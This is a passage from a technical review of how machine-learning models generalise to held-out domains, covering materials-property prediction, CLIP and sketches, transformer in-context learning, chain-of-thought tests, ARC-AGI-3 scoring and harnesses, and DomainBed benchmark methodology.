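The worst failures were on hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, with a negative R² for the first two. ALIGNN consistently overestimated the energies of hydrogen and oxygen compounds, but its predictions still correlated with the true values (0.7 and 0.9), so they could be useful for ranking candidates. To find the cause, Li and colleagues trained a second model to predict the first one's errors and measured which inputs it used. For all three elements, it relied mostly on chemical composition and much less on crystal structure. Performance across elements was only weakly related to training set size, with a rank correlation of −0.2.

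A model can make predictions for an unseen element only if its inputs relate that element to familiar ones. ALIGNN and the tree models describe elements by properties such as electronegativity and position in the periodic table, so a missing element may lie between elements the model has seen. LLM-Prop treats each chemical symbol as a separate token. It did well on ordinary test data but was the worst model in most of Li and colleagues' single-element tasks. Fu, Omee and Hu (2024), in *Physical Encoding Improves OOD Performance in Deep Learning Materials Property Prediction*, likewise found that describing elements by physical properties works better on unfamiliar materials than giving each element an arbitrary code, especially with small training sets. *Advancing Universal Deep Learning for Electronic-Structure Hamiltonian Prediction of Materials* (2025) credits such a physical description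 for a very small error on a structure containing neon, an element absent from the training data, but this result comes from a single structure.

With suitable inputs, a model can generalise to a metal it has not seen from a small training set. Li and colleagues built a dataset of about 1,200 structures composed of only six metals, from chromium to copper. When they left one metal at a time out of the training data, boosted trees had an R² between 0.87 and 0.93 on the missing metal, compared with 0.93 on ordinary test data.

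### Coverage and the effect of more data

To explain the differences between tasks, Li and colleagues used their coverage measure, which is based on the model's representation of each material. In one database, predictions for the few oxygen materials in well-covered regions had an R² above 0.9, while predictions for the rest had an R² close to 0. In another database, predictions for the 13% of hydrogen materials in covered regions had an R² of 0.8. Many tasks that sound difficult were well covered. An earlier study trained models on materials with fewer than five elements and described their accurate predictions for materials with five or more as an emergent ability of large models. By the coverage measure, 92% of the materials with five or more elements lie in covered regions.

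Whether more data helped also depended on coverage. As the training set grew, errors fell steadily on ordinary test data and on materials with five or more elements. But for hydrogen compounds in the largest database, the error grew about fivefold as the number of training materials without hydrogen rose from 10,000 to a million. For fluorine compounds in the Materials Project, the error rose as the training set grew from 100 materials to 100,000. Longer training had a similar effect. With boosted trees, the error on fluorine compounds fell for about 20 rounds and then rose, while the error on ordinary test data kept falling. In the journal version, published in *Communications Materials* in 2025, Li and colleagues describe the effects of more data and training on such tasks as limited or adverse.

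By their account, the models increasingly fitted chemistry that does not carry over to hydrogen or fluorine. The harm may be partly avoidable, because the researchers chose the training settings for ordinary accuracy and used them for every task. Stopping training after 20 rounds would have helped with fluorine, but nobody could have known that without data on fluorine compounds.

The coverage analysis is not fully independent of the failures it explains. For neural networks, the representation comes from the model trained without the element. A model that has not learned how oxygen relates to other elements may therefore also place oxygen compounds far from the rest. The tree models avoid this problem because their inputs are fixed before training.

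Coverage may also reconcile these results with an earlier finding by some of the same researchers. Li, DeCost and colleagues (2022) found that models trained on the 2018 version of the Materials Project could do much worse on compounds added by 2021, even though nobody had removed an element from the training data. If coverage matters more than which group is missing, new compounds of familiar elements can be harder to predict than compounds of an element the model never saw in training.

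In *Are Scaling Laws of Universal MLIPs Universal?*, Keane, Onwuli and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the energy of a structure and the forces on its atoms. They used between 10,000 and 1.16 million training structures, chosen at random or by one of nine other rules. They tested the models on two sets, one from the same source as the training data and one with a different mix of chemistry. Six of the rules were meant to select structures with diverse embeddings, but these often did worse than random choice. A rule that spread the selection across chemical formulas did slightly worse than random choice on the first test set but much better on the second.

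The best predictor of the loss was how well the selected data represented the chemistry of the test set. The rank correlation between the mismatch in chemistry and the loss, both relative to random selection, was between 0.68 and 0.89. Data can therefore be spread widely over a representation without covering the part where the test data lie. More data generally reduced the errors in this study. This doesn't contradict the results on hydrogen and fluorine, because Keane and colleagues did not remove any elements from the training data.

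A model can also fail when a task requires two kinds of prediction and the training data cover only one. *Surface Stability Modeling with Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025) tested models on cleavage energy, the energy needed to split a crystal and expose a surface. Models trained on one broad dataset all had an R² above 0.88, while a model trained only on catalyst surfaces had an R² of −2.56. The paper suggests that this is because the calculation needs the energies of both the intact crystal and the surface, and the catalyst data contain no intact crystals.

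Partial exposure seems to help more with materials than with sketches. *Transfer Learning from Homogeneous to Heterogeneous* tested a model of molybdenum alloys on added elements. The average energy error was 77 meV per atom when the element was absent from the fine-tuning data and 20 meV when the data included some exposure to it, although the error for chromium was still 136 meV with exposure. One possible reason is that the alloy model predicts a number, so it can't be biased towards a list of familiar answers, as CLIP is when it has trained on sketches of only 330 of the 345 objects.

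### Models whose training data are secret

All these experiments require control over the training data. OpenAI has not published the images used to train the original CLIP, so outside researchers train their own versions on open collections such as LAION. This lets them estimate what sketches contribute to a CLIP-like model, but not how many sketches were in the original's training data.

A high score on sketches is ambiguous. In the experiment by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, models trained with and without renditions were almost equally accurate on photographs, and a user without access to the training data could not tell whether a good score on renditions came from extrapolation or exposure. A low score is also ambiguous, because some domains are difficult even for models trained on them. When Kempf and colleagues included infographics of the test objects in a varied training set, accuracy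 on new infographics was still only 18.8%.

The size of the loss in one removal experiment does not necessarily apply to another model. In the photographs-only condition, Kempf and colleagues measured 19.6% on sketches with one image network and 5.9% with another. When they replaced the ImageNet photographs with CC12M, a larger web dataset, they measured 48.3%, but CC12M contains many sketches and clipart images, so the condition no longer excluded the test domain.

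If a model's weights are public, researchers can try to make it forget a domain instead of retraining it. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) does this with CLIP, on the grounds that retraining without particular domains would cost too much. It fine-tunes CLIP to lose information about DomainNet's images while also training it on 595,000 other captioned images to preserve its general abilities. The result only approximates a model that never saw the domain. If the altered model still does well on sketches, for example, the forgetting may have been incomplete. If it does badly, the procedure may have damaged abilities that a model trained without sketches would have had.

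## Controlled experiments: language models on unfamiliar kinds of task

For a language model, the domain missing from training may be a kind of task rather than a kind of image. Because the training data of commercial models are mostly secret, the best-controlled experiments train small models from scratch on invented tasks. These models use the *transformer*, the network design behind most current language models.

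### Fitting a line from examples in the prompt

A language model can often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. This is called *in-context learning*. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) separates learning a new task in this way from recovering one that appeared in its training, though a correct answer alone does not show which has happened.

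In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model could solve linear regression tasks it had not seen in training. Each task is a vector w of eight numbers. The prompt gives up to 16 inputs x, each with the answer w·x plus noise, and the model predicts the answer for the next input. They trained the model on a fixed set of M tasks drawn from a normal distribution and tested it on fresh draws from the same distribution.

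The best possible learner for the training data would consider only those M tasks. Its estimate is

$$\hat w=\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\,w^{(i)},$$

where p_i is the probability of training task i given the examples in the prompt. This estimate never leaves the convex hull of the training tasks. With a clear enough prompt, it is nearly always close to a single one of them. The best learner for new tasks is instead ridge regression, a standard method that fits a line while keeping its coefficients small.

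With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the first learner and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks it moved towards ridge regression, and Raventós and colleagues locate a threshold between 2^14 and 2^15 tasks (about 16,000 to 33,000). Training on more examples of the same tasks tied the model more closely to those tasks below the threshold, but improved its performance on new tasks above it. A smaller transformer had its threshold at about 2,900 tasks. Above the threshold, the model generalises because it does not fully minimise its training loss, which would have been lower if it had behaved like the first learner.

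All the new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks, so this is the case where domains are random draws. In eight dimensions, most new draws probably also lie inside the convex hull of 16,000 earlier ones.

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, left a region of tasks out of training. Each task is a vector of length 1 in ten dimensions, so together the tasks form the surface of a sphere. The training tasks come only from a cap extending to an angle φ from one pole, while the test covers the whole sphere in narrow bands. The team trained 12 models, with φ from 15° to 180°.

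When φ was below about 120°, the models did well inside the cap and worse outside it. Above 120° they did about equally well everywhere, including near the opposite pole, where the nearest training task was almost 60° away. The threshold was about the same with 2, 3 or 10 layers and with fewer dimensions, but it rose to about 135° with noisy answers.

The missing region is smaller than the angle suggests. A cap of 120° covers 75% of an ordinary sphere but about 94% of a sphere in ten dimensions, and the 135° cap for the noisy case covers more than 99%. Full generalisation in this experiment therefore required training on nearly all of the task space. For any cap wider than 90°, each missing task w also has its mirror image −w in the training region, so a model could solve it by flipping the signs of the answers. Partial generalisation appeared with much smaller caps. From 45° onwards, the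 transformers did better near the opposite pole than a learner that always picks a task inside the cap.

The number of tasks within the training region also mattered. Goddard and colleagues trained 480 further models on between 4 and 2,048 tasks from caps of different sizes. Models trained on few tasks failed even inside the cap, and models trained on many tasks from a narrow cap worked only inside it. Only models trained on many tasks from a wide cap had low error everywhere.

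Every task in the main experiment is linear, so one procedure solves them all. Transformers do less well when the procedure has to change. In a 2023 study by Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni, cited by Goddard and colleagues, the relationship between the prompt and the correct answer differed between training and test, and the models largely failed even after varied training. In *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested a GPT-2 model on kinds of mathematical functions that were absent from its training. It behaved as if it were choosing the function it had learned that best fitted the prompt.

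### Step-by-step reasoning with two operations

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, a practice called *chain-of-thought* reasoning. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, tested whether models can apply it beyond their training data. Their tasks use two operations on short strings of letters. R moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. S moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each instruction names two operations to carry out in order, and the model writes the intermediate result and then the answer.

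Models trained from scratch were perfect on new strings with familiar instructions. On new instructions they did as follows.

| Instructions in training | Test instruction | Correct steps | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR, RS, SR | SS | 100% | 0.01% |
| RS, SR, SS | RR | 100% | 0.01% |
| RS | SR | 0% | 100% |
| SR | RS | 0% | 100% |

In the last two rows the model carried out the operations in the familiar order, but the answers were still right because R and S give the same result in either order. In the first two rows it wrote a correct intermediate step and then finished as it would have for a familiar instruction. The remaining 0.01% is due to chance, because R and S do the same thing to some strings, such as ANAN. Of the 456,976 four-letter strings, 26 (0.006%) have this property.

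Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution, but models were bound to fail some of their tests because the training data did not determine the right answer. In two of the conditions where accuracy was 0%, the training data contained only the instruction RR, and the test instruction included S. Operation names are arbitrary, so no learner could know what S does without having seen it. Training data with only one instruction also cannot teach a model to read instructions.

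The first two rows are a fair test, because both operations occur in both positions during training. But three instructions provide very little variety. Raventós and colleagues needed thousands of tasks before a transformer began computing rather than recalling, and Uselis and colleagues likewise found that image models recombine attributes only after training on many values. When Zhao and colleagues replaced R with a third operation, accuracy on the corresponding tests was between 7% and 10%, still poor but well above zero.

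The results for length are similar. Models trained only on four-letter strings got no strings of three or five letters right, and tended to add or drop letters to produce four. Performance improved when the training text came in segments of varying length. Adding a share of about 0.015% of examples with the new instruction was also enough for a model to learn it quickly.

Two pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, showed the same pattern after fine-tuning on the letter tasks. On new combinations of familiar operations, LLaMA3-8B scored 8.52% and Qwen3-14B scored 0.01%. Both models' scores also fell from 100% to nearly zero as random noise in the prompt rose to 30%. Part of that loss may be unavoidable, since some of the noise deletes or replaces parts of the problem.

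The paper also gives a theorem:

$$R_{\text{test}}\le \hat R_{\text{train}}+2B\,\Delta+B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here B is the largest possible loss, n is the number of training examples, and 1 − δ is the probability with which the bound holds. Δ is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no example in common. A test on a new instruction has no example in common with the training data, so Δ is 1 and the bound is at least 2B, twice the largest possible loss. This holds however similar the new instruction is to the old ones. Because the bound is an upper bound, it also could not show that a model must fail.

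The experiments support the narrower claim that a model trained on a handful of instructions copies their pattern, and that its written steps can be right when its answer is wrong, or the reverse. The experiments provide much less evidence about models trained on a huge range of tasks, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure how different their tests were from those models' pretraining data.

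### New combinations and new strategies in mathematics

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, built a more realistic test from 40 computer-generated families of mathematics problems. They distinguish three ways in which a test problem can go beyond the training problems:

- In *exploratory* generalisation, the method stays the same but the problem is larger, such as counting rectangles in a 12-sided figure after training on an 8-sided one.
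- *Compositional* generalisation requires two methods that the model learned separately.
- *Transformative* generalisation requires a different method. For example, the training problems ask how many five-letter words one can form from three Cs, two As and two Ts, which is easy to solve case by case. The test problem asks for words of length n from n − 1 copies each of three letters. Case-by-case counting is hopeless here, but only the three words that repeat a single letter are impossible, so the answer is 3^n − 3.

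They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, using about 1,000 problems per experiment. Training on the two easiest levels of a logic puzzle raised accuracy by 61 percentage points on those levels and by 53 on harder puzzles. In geometry the gains were 31 and 8 points. For greatest common divisors, accuracy on level 5 stayed at 3% even after training on levels 1 to 4.

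On compositional problems, the model improved at each separate skill, but in almost all cases this did not carry over to problems that required both. On transformative problems, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. For matrix rank problems that needed a new method, the model did fairly well before training, and training made it worse.

These results concern what a model learns from a thousand narrow problems. Rewarding one method on all of them does little to encourage others, and the decline on matrix rank suggests that such training can suppress methods the model could already use. The test problems can be called new only relative to this extra training, because Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar ones. Earlier exposure would explain successes better than failures, so this possibility does not weaken the negative results.

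Sun and colleagues also tested four leading models of early 2025, among them DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, without further training. Accuracy started high and fell towards zero as the problems grew. This does not necessarily mean that the larger problems were unfamiliar, because longer solutions leave more room for error. A solver that gets 99% of its steps right will finish a hundred-step problem without an error only 37% of the time. In its incorrect solutions to matrix problems, DeepSeek-R1 devoted about 65% of its work to calculation at the lowest level and less than 40% at the highest, where it guessed more. The calculations it did make were more accurate at the higher levels. Some failures therefore occurred because the model did not carry out a method it could apply.

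Later models have far surpassed these four. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) credits the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem about graphs. Because the problem was open, the model cannot have copied the proof from its training data, but it may have combined known techniques, which *OMEGA* calls composition. One success also does not show how often such attempts fail.

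### Puzzles designed to resist recall

The ARC-AGI benchmarks consist of puzzles whose rules the solver has to discover. François Chollet, whose account of interpolation on a curved surface came up earlier, created the series, and the ARC Prize Foundation runs it. In the first two versions, a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule, and the solver applies it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two people without special training solved each task in ARC-AGI-2. According to Chollet and colleagues, the best AI score on that version was 3.0% in May 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 90.4% in July 2026, and OpenAI reported 95.0% for its GPT-6 Astra in September.

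ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions. A player has to work out the goal as well as the rules. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes the scoring. For each level, the score is

$$\min\left(1,\left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^2\right),$$

where the human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A low score can therefore mean slow play as well as failure. A model that solved every level with 14 times as many actions as the human would score about 0.5%, and one that needed 26% more would score about 63%.

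When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, ARC Prize put the best score at 0.50%. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8%, Claude Opus 5 30.2%, and GPT-6 Astra 62.7%. These scores come from the standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the games, which keeps only the notes the model writes. With another harness that preserves the model's earlier reasoning, Astra scored 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared this 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores come from different harnesses.

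How to interpret the low scores depends partly on the harness. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard, but Sol solved all six levels in OpenAI's setup, which retains earlier reasoning. Sol's failure in the official test was at least partly due to a lack of retained reasoning, so it is weak evidence that the model couldn't work out the game. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts such general-purpose settings as fair, but not software written for the benchmark. One reason for the distinction, given in The Decoder's report on the launch, is that a hand-made harness scored 97.1% on a known game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

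### Extrapolation or wider training data?

The case for real extrapolation starts with the scored games, which are not public and which ARC Prize says models therefore cannot memorise. ARC Prize also reports that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact logical rules, invented its own shorthand to track the state of play, and used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. The rules support the case for extrapolation because a model that only recalled solutions would not need them.

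A hidden test set prevents a model from recalling particular games, but the model may still have practised on similar ones. That would be domain contamination, as with CLIP and sketches. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The company could have trained it on similar puzzles, although there is no evidence that it did.

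The same article describes a more direct test on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on a particular genre of puzzle, but the training data cannot be identified from Witness results. The most informative comparison also involves only two games, and the article gives no Witness result for Astra.

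The regression experiments suggest that the two readings are compatible. Once the training tasks were varied enough, a transformer stopped matching new tasks to old ones and applied a general procedure. Practice on thousands of puzzle games could have the same effect on a language model, in which case wider training data would cause real extrapolation rather than be an alternative explanation. The disagreement would then be about how far the procedure generalises. In the experiment by Goddard and colleagues, it worked across the whole sphere only after training on most of it, and it was still a procedure for linear tasks.

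The strongest test of whether practice on puzzle games explains ARC-AGI-3 scores would be for a developer to train two otherwise identical models, one with such games in the reinforcement-learning stage and one without. If the two scored about the same, the practice would not explain their scores. Outsiders could instead build games with mechanics ranging from common to unheard-of, and measure how quickly models' and people's scores fall as the mechanics become less common. People also find strange rules harder, so only a steeper decline for the models would suggest that the models depend on training coverage.

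A simpler test is to score a finished model on a new format the day the format is released, before any developer can prepare for it. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, none of the models tested scored above 0.50%, although the squared penalty and the standard harness probably understated their ability.

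## Real held-out domains: benchmarks and hospitals

Many datasets come divided into domains. PACS, for example, contains art, cartoons, photographs and sketches of the same kinds of object. In *leave-one-domain-out* testing, researchers train a model on three of these styles and test it on the fourth, repeat until every style has been the test domain once, and average the four scores. They should not use the test domain's labels in training, but those labels can still influence the result, because researchers usually train several models and may use the labels to choose between them.

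### How choosing a model can leak the answer

Every training method has settings, such as the learning rate or the strength of a penalty. Researchers usually train a model with each of many combinations of settings and keep one. If they keep the one with the highest score on the held-out domain, that domain is no longer unseen, and chance alone raises the score. For example, if 20 versions of a model are equally good and their test scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the highest of the 20 scores will be, on average, 1.9 points above the true level.

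Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argue that a method is incomplete until it specifies how to choose its settings. They compare three rules:

- Training-domain validation sets aside part of each training domain and picks the model that does best there. It assumes that the new domain resembles the old ones.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation holds out each training domain in turn, picks the settings with the best average on the held-out ones, and retrains on all of them. It assumes that domains are draws from one population.
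- Test-domain validation, or the "oracle", uses labelled data from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid way to run a benchmark, and allowed only one look per combination of settings.

Their results on Coloured MNIST, averaged over its held-out domains, show how much the rule matters.

| Accuracy on Coloured MNIST | ERM | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 51.5% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
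| Leave-one-domain-out validation | 36.7% | 40.3% | 36.9% |
| Test-domain validation | 57.8% | 67.7% | 67.0% |

IRM and V-REx beat ERM by more than nine points with oracle model selection, but by at most half a point with training-domain validation. When the training data are the two domains where colour predicts the label well, a model that uses colour scores about 10 points higher on validation data than one that uses shape, so training-domain validation selects the colour model even if the method has also produced the shape model. Someone with no labels from the new domain would not get the advantage in the last row.

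Some later papers limit tuning. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) chooses one configuration by validation accuracy on PACS and uses it for every dataset, because extensive tuning may bias the benchmarks.

### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a collection of seven image datasets, to compare methods under equal conditions. Two are versions of MNIST, one with coloured digits and one with rotated digits. The domains within PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet differ in style, VLCS combines four older photograph collections, and Terra Incognita contains wildlife-camera images of animals at different locations. They ran ERM and 13 other methods with 20 random combinations of settings each and repeated the whole study three times, training 58,000 models in total. Except on the MNIST datasets, every model started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet,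 which is a larger network than ResNet18.

| Average accuracy on seven datasets | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out validation | Test-domain validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.6% | 63.2% | 68.7% |
| CORAL | 67.5% | 65.0% | 69.2% |
| Mixup | 66.7% | 63.8% | 69.0% |
| Group DRO | 64.8% | 62.7% | 67.9% |
| IRM | 65.4% | 62.0% | 66.9% |
| V-REx | 65.6% | 60.6% | 68.2% |

CORAL, which matches the mean and covariance of features across domains, had the highest average under all three rules. In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's table, it beat ERM by 1.8 points under leave-one-domain-out validation, although they conclude that no method beat ERM by more than one point under any rule. They report that no gain over ERM was statistically significant.

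Earlier papers had reported larger gains. For instance, a method called RSC had a published accuracy of 87.8% on PACS but scored 85.2% in DomainBed, slightly below ERM's 85.5%. The choice of network mattered more than the method. Replacing ResNet-18 with ResNet-50 raised ERM's average on the five datasets of real images by 3.7 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that, among models pretrained on ImageNet, accuracy on new domains mainly follows accuracy on ImageNet.

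The near-tie is less informative than it seems, because many of these methods become ERM when one of their settings is zero. A search over settings can therefore make a useless method match ERM by switching it off. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also stress that a negative result holds only for the conditions tested.

### Natural shifts

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz doubted that DomainBed's datasets were realistic tests, because anyone who needs to classify cartoons can collect and label some instead of training only on other styles. They suggested medical images from different hospitals and self-driving cars in different cities as more realistic alternatives.

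The *WILDS* collection tests models on domains that users meet in practice, such as new hospitals and camera traps. On each of its datasets, models trained in the standard way did substantially worse on new domains than on familiar ones, and existing methods for distribution shift did not close the gap. *WILDS* has enough camera traps to estimate how much cameras vary, but too few training hospitals to estimate how much hospitals vary.

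A benchmark with natural domains gives a more relevant score, but the cause of a failure is harder to find. In Coloured MNIST, researchers know that only the link between colour and label changed. Between two camera traps, the background, the lighting, the camera angle and the mix of animals may all change at once.

### Pretraining and the scores since DomainBed

Scores on the DomainBed datasets have risen a lot since 2021, largely because researchers now start from stronger pretrained models. DomainBed measured 85.5% for ERM on PACS, while *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports 96.7% for ERM with a linear classifier on a version of CLIP. With DINOv2, the same method scored 87.6% on the smallest network and 96.1% on the largest. The gain from the paper's own method, which gives the classifier information about the domain, shrank as the networks grew.

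Better training also helps. *ERM++* (2023) keeps ERM's objective but improves the training procedure. It reports a 15% gain over ERM with vision transformers, and finds that specialised methods also do better when they build on this improved baseline. A new method that beats only the 2021 version of ERM may therefore not beat ERM with better training.

CLIP was trained on web data, which contain many sketches, so it could score well on the sketches in PACS without transferring anything from the other three styles. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) tested how much the benchmark scores depend on what the model learned before fine-tuning. They used DomainBed's five datasets of real images and an open version of CLIP trained on LAION-400M.

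They first measured how close each test image was to the pretraining data, using its similarity to the most similar image in LAION-400M. This only weakly predicted accuracy after fine-tuning. *Alignment*, the similarity between the embedding of the test image and that of a caption naming its correct label, measured before any fine-tuning, was a better predictor. They discarded images with very low alignment, many of which had wrong labels, and the few with very high alignment, which often contained the label as written text. They split the rest at an alignment score of 0.21.

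| Average accuracy | Well-aligned images | Poorly aligned images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% | 71.5% |
| ERM | 71.1% | 47.0% | 65.5% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% | 78.1% |
| MIRO and MPA combined | 84.1% | 57.2% | 77.7% |
| Trained on the test domain as well | 91.0% | 75.8% | 86.8% |

Fine-tuning with ERM made the pretrained model worse on average. CLIPood, the best single method, keeps the weights and outputs close to those of the pretrained model. It beat ERM by 12.6 points on all images, but 6 of those points are what ERM lost relative to the pretrained model. The comparison is also less strict than DomainBed's, because Teterwak and colleagues used the settings each method's authors recommended, without retuning them.

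They conclude that current methods mostly rely on pretraining and learn few new features that generalise. The figures only partly support this. CLIPood gained 5.7 points over CLIP before fine-tuning on well-aligned images and 9.0 on poorly aligned ones, so training on the other domains helped with images that pretraining had handled badly. However, the gap to the model trained on the test domain was much larger for poorly aligned images, and CLIPood closed only about a third of it, compared with about half for well-aligned images.

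The split is also partly circular. CLIP picks the most similar caption, so images that align well with their correct caption tend to be ones it already classifies correctly. Teterwak and colleagues set the split at 0.21 because accuracy began to rise there. Poorly aligned images are also harder in other ways. The object is often small or shares the picture with others, and even the model trained on the test domain did 15 points worse on them. It is more surprising that fine-tuning on thousands of labelled images from other domains removed so little of the difference.

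Terra Incognita is the exception among the five datasets. CLIP scored 33.2% there without fine-tuning, ERM 39.0% and CLIPood 58.5%, while training on the test domain gave 92.4%. The images evidently contain enough information to identify the animals, but neither web pretraining nor training on other cameras taught the model to use it. On PACS, CLIPood came within half a point of the model trained on the test domain, so PACS is now of little use for comparing good methods.

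### Does ERM still hold its own in 2026?

In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the DomainBed comparison for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They compared ERM with eight specialised methods on six datasets, training 7,402 networks in total. They tried each method with its default settings and ten random alternatives, and selected models using only the training domains. One of the eight methods, MOOSA, adds training tasks such as predicting one kind of input from another.

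| Average accuracy | ERM | MOOSA | Trained on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in three kitchens | 63.0% | 67.5% | 74.5% |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures | 67.9% | 70.2% | 91.7% |
| Faults in a motor under four operating conditions | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment of speakers in three video collections | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

The first two rows use video, sound and the motion between frames. Dong and colleagues also tested each pair of these inputs, which makes ten average scores in all. They call the gains over ERM marginal in their abstract, which understates the 8.3-point gain on motor faults. MOOSA beat ERM on all ten scores, by a mean of 3.5 points, and CMRF and JAT did so by smaller margins. The ranking of the specialised methods varied between tests. MBCD, for example, was the best method on kitchen actions with video and sound, but the worst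 on motor faults, where it did slightly worse than ERM.

Some methods can now beat well-tuned ERM on some kinds of data, but this does not show that they extrapolate to new domains. Several of them improve how a network combines its inputs, which could also help on familiar domains. The gap to a model trained on the test domain also remained large, at more than 20 points for motor faults.

*Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) compared training objectives on data from phones' motion sensors and found none significantly better than empirical risk minimisation (ERM) overall. In one of its two test settings, several were significantly worse. ERM++ came closest to an improvement, but its 0.8-point gain was not significant, and it beat ERM in only 52.9% of runs.

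### Making new domains from old ones

Some methods create artificial domains between or beyond the training domains instead of changing the objective. The simplest is Mixup, which in DomainBed's version averages examples from different domains. Its average accuracy under training-domain validation was 66.7%, compared with 66.6% for ERM.

Cao and Chen, in *Mixup-Induced Domain Extrapolation for Domain Generalization*, published in 2024, combine the statistics of whole domains. Their method, EDM, computes the mean and standard deviation of each image channel in each training domain, which roughly amount to brightness and contrast in each colour. To go beyond the training domains, it treats each domain n as a mixture of the others and an unknown, more extreme domain, and solves for the latter:

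$$D_n^{E} = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}D_n - \sum_{i\neq n}\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_n}D_i,$$

where the λ are random non-negative weights that sum to 1. The weights on the right also sum to 1, and all but one are negative or zero, as in the worst case for REx. With two domains of mean brightness 0.4 and 0.6 and equal λ, the extreme domains have a brightness of 0.2 and 0.8. EDM then mixes these extreme domains and shifts each training image to the resulting statistics, while keeping its label:

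$$x_a = \frac{x-\mu_n}{\sigma_n}\,\sigma_a+\mu_a.$$

Unlike affine combinations of distributions, EDM produces images that no training domain contained. But it can only vary brightness and contrast, so a darkened photograph of a dog keeps the same texture and outlines and still looks like a photograph.

Cao and Chen tested EDM with ResNet-18, both alone and added to other methods. In the table, "interpolation" means artificial domains only between the training domains.

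| Average accuracy | ERM | ERM with interpolation | ERM with EDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 82.75% | 84.48% | 84.84% |
| Office-Home | 63.54% | 63.83% | 64.56% |
| DomainNet | 40.10% | – | 40.34% |

On PACS, most of the gain came from interpolation, and extrapolation added only 0.36 points. The paper's largest improvement, 5.73 points, came from adding EDM to DANN, a method for making domains indistinguishable, on sketches. Interpolation alone gave 4.58 of those points. On Office-Home, extrapolation contributed more than interpolation.

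Nobody appears to have tested EDM in a DomainBed-style comparison, where every method gets the same tuning, so we don't know whether its gains would hold up, and there are reasons to doubt it. On PACS, Cao and Chen reran only some of the competing methods, and they don't mark the ERM figure as their own. On DomainNet, they ran every method themselves, and the gain was 0.24 points. For comparison, switching from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 in DomainBed raised ERM's accuracy on PACS by 6.4 points with the usual image augmentation.

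MixStyle, a related method that mixes the statistics of pairs of images inside the network, has done badly in at least one later comparison. It beats ERM on PACS by 1.4 points in Cao and Chen's table, but in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) it averages 54.4% on four datasets, compared with 59.8% for ERM. The 2026 paper also lists 61.9% for ERM with a small vision transformer, the same as SAGM, a strong specialised method, achieves with ResNet-50.

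Cao and Chen motivate EDM with a bound that gets tighter as the number of training domains N grows. One of its terms is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{2(N-1)}}.$$

With three training domains and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), this is 1.01, so the bound exceeds the largest possible error rate for any data. More domains would help, but the theorem requires them to be independent draws from the population of domains. Artificial domains computed from the existing three are not independent, so they do not increase N. If EDM helps, it probably does so by making the network less sensitive to brightness and contrast, as ordinary image augmentation does.

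### Models that move between hospitals

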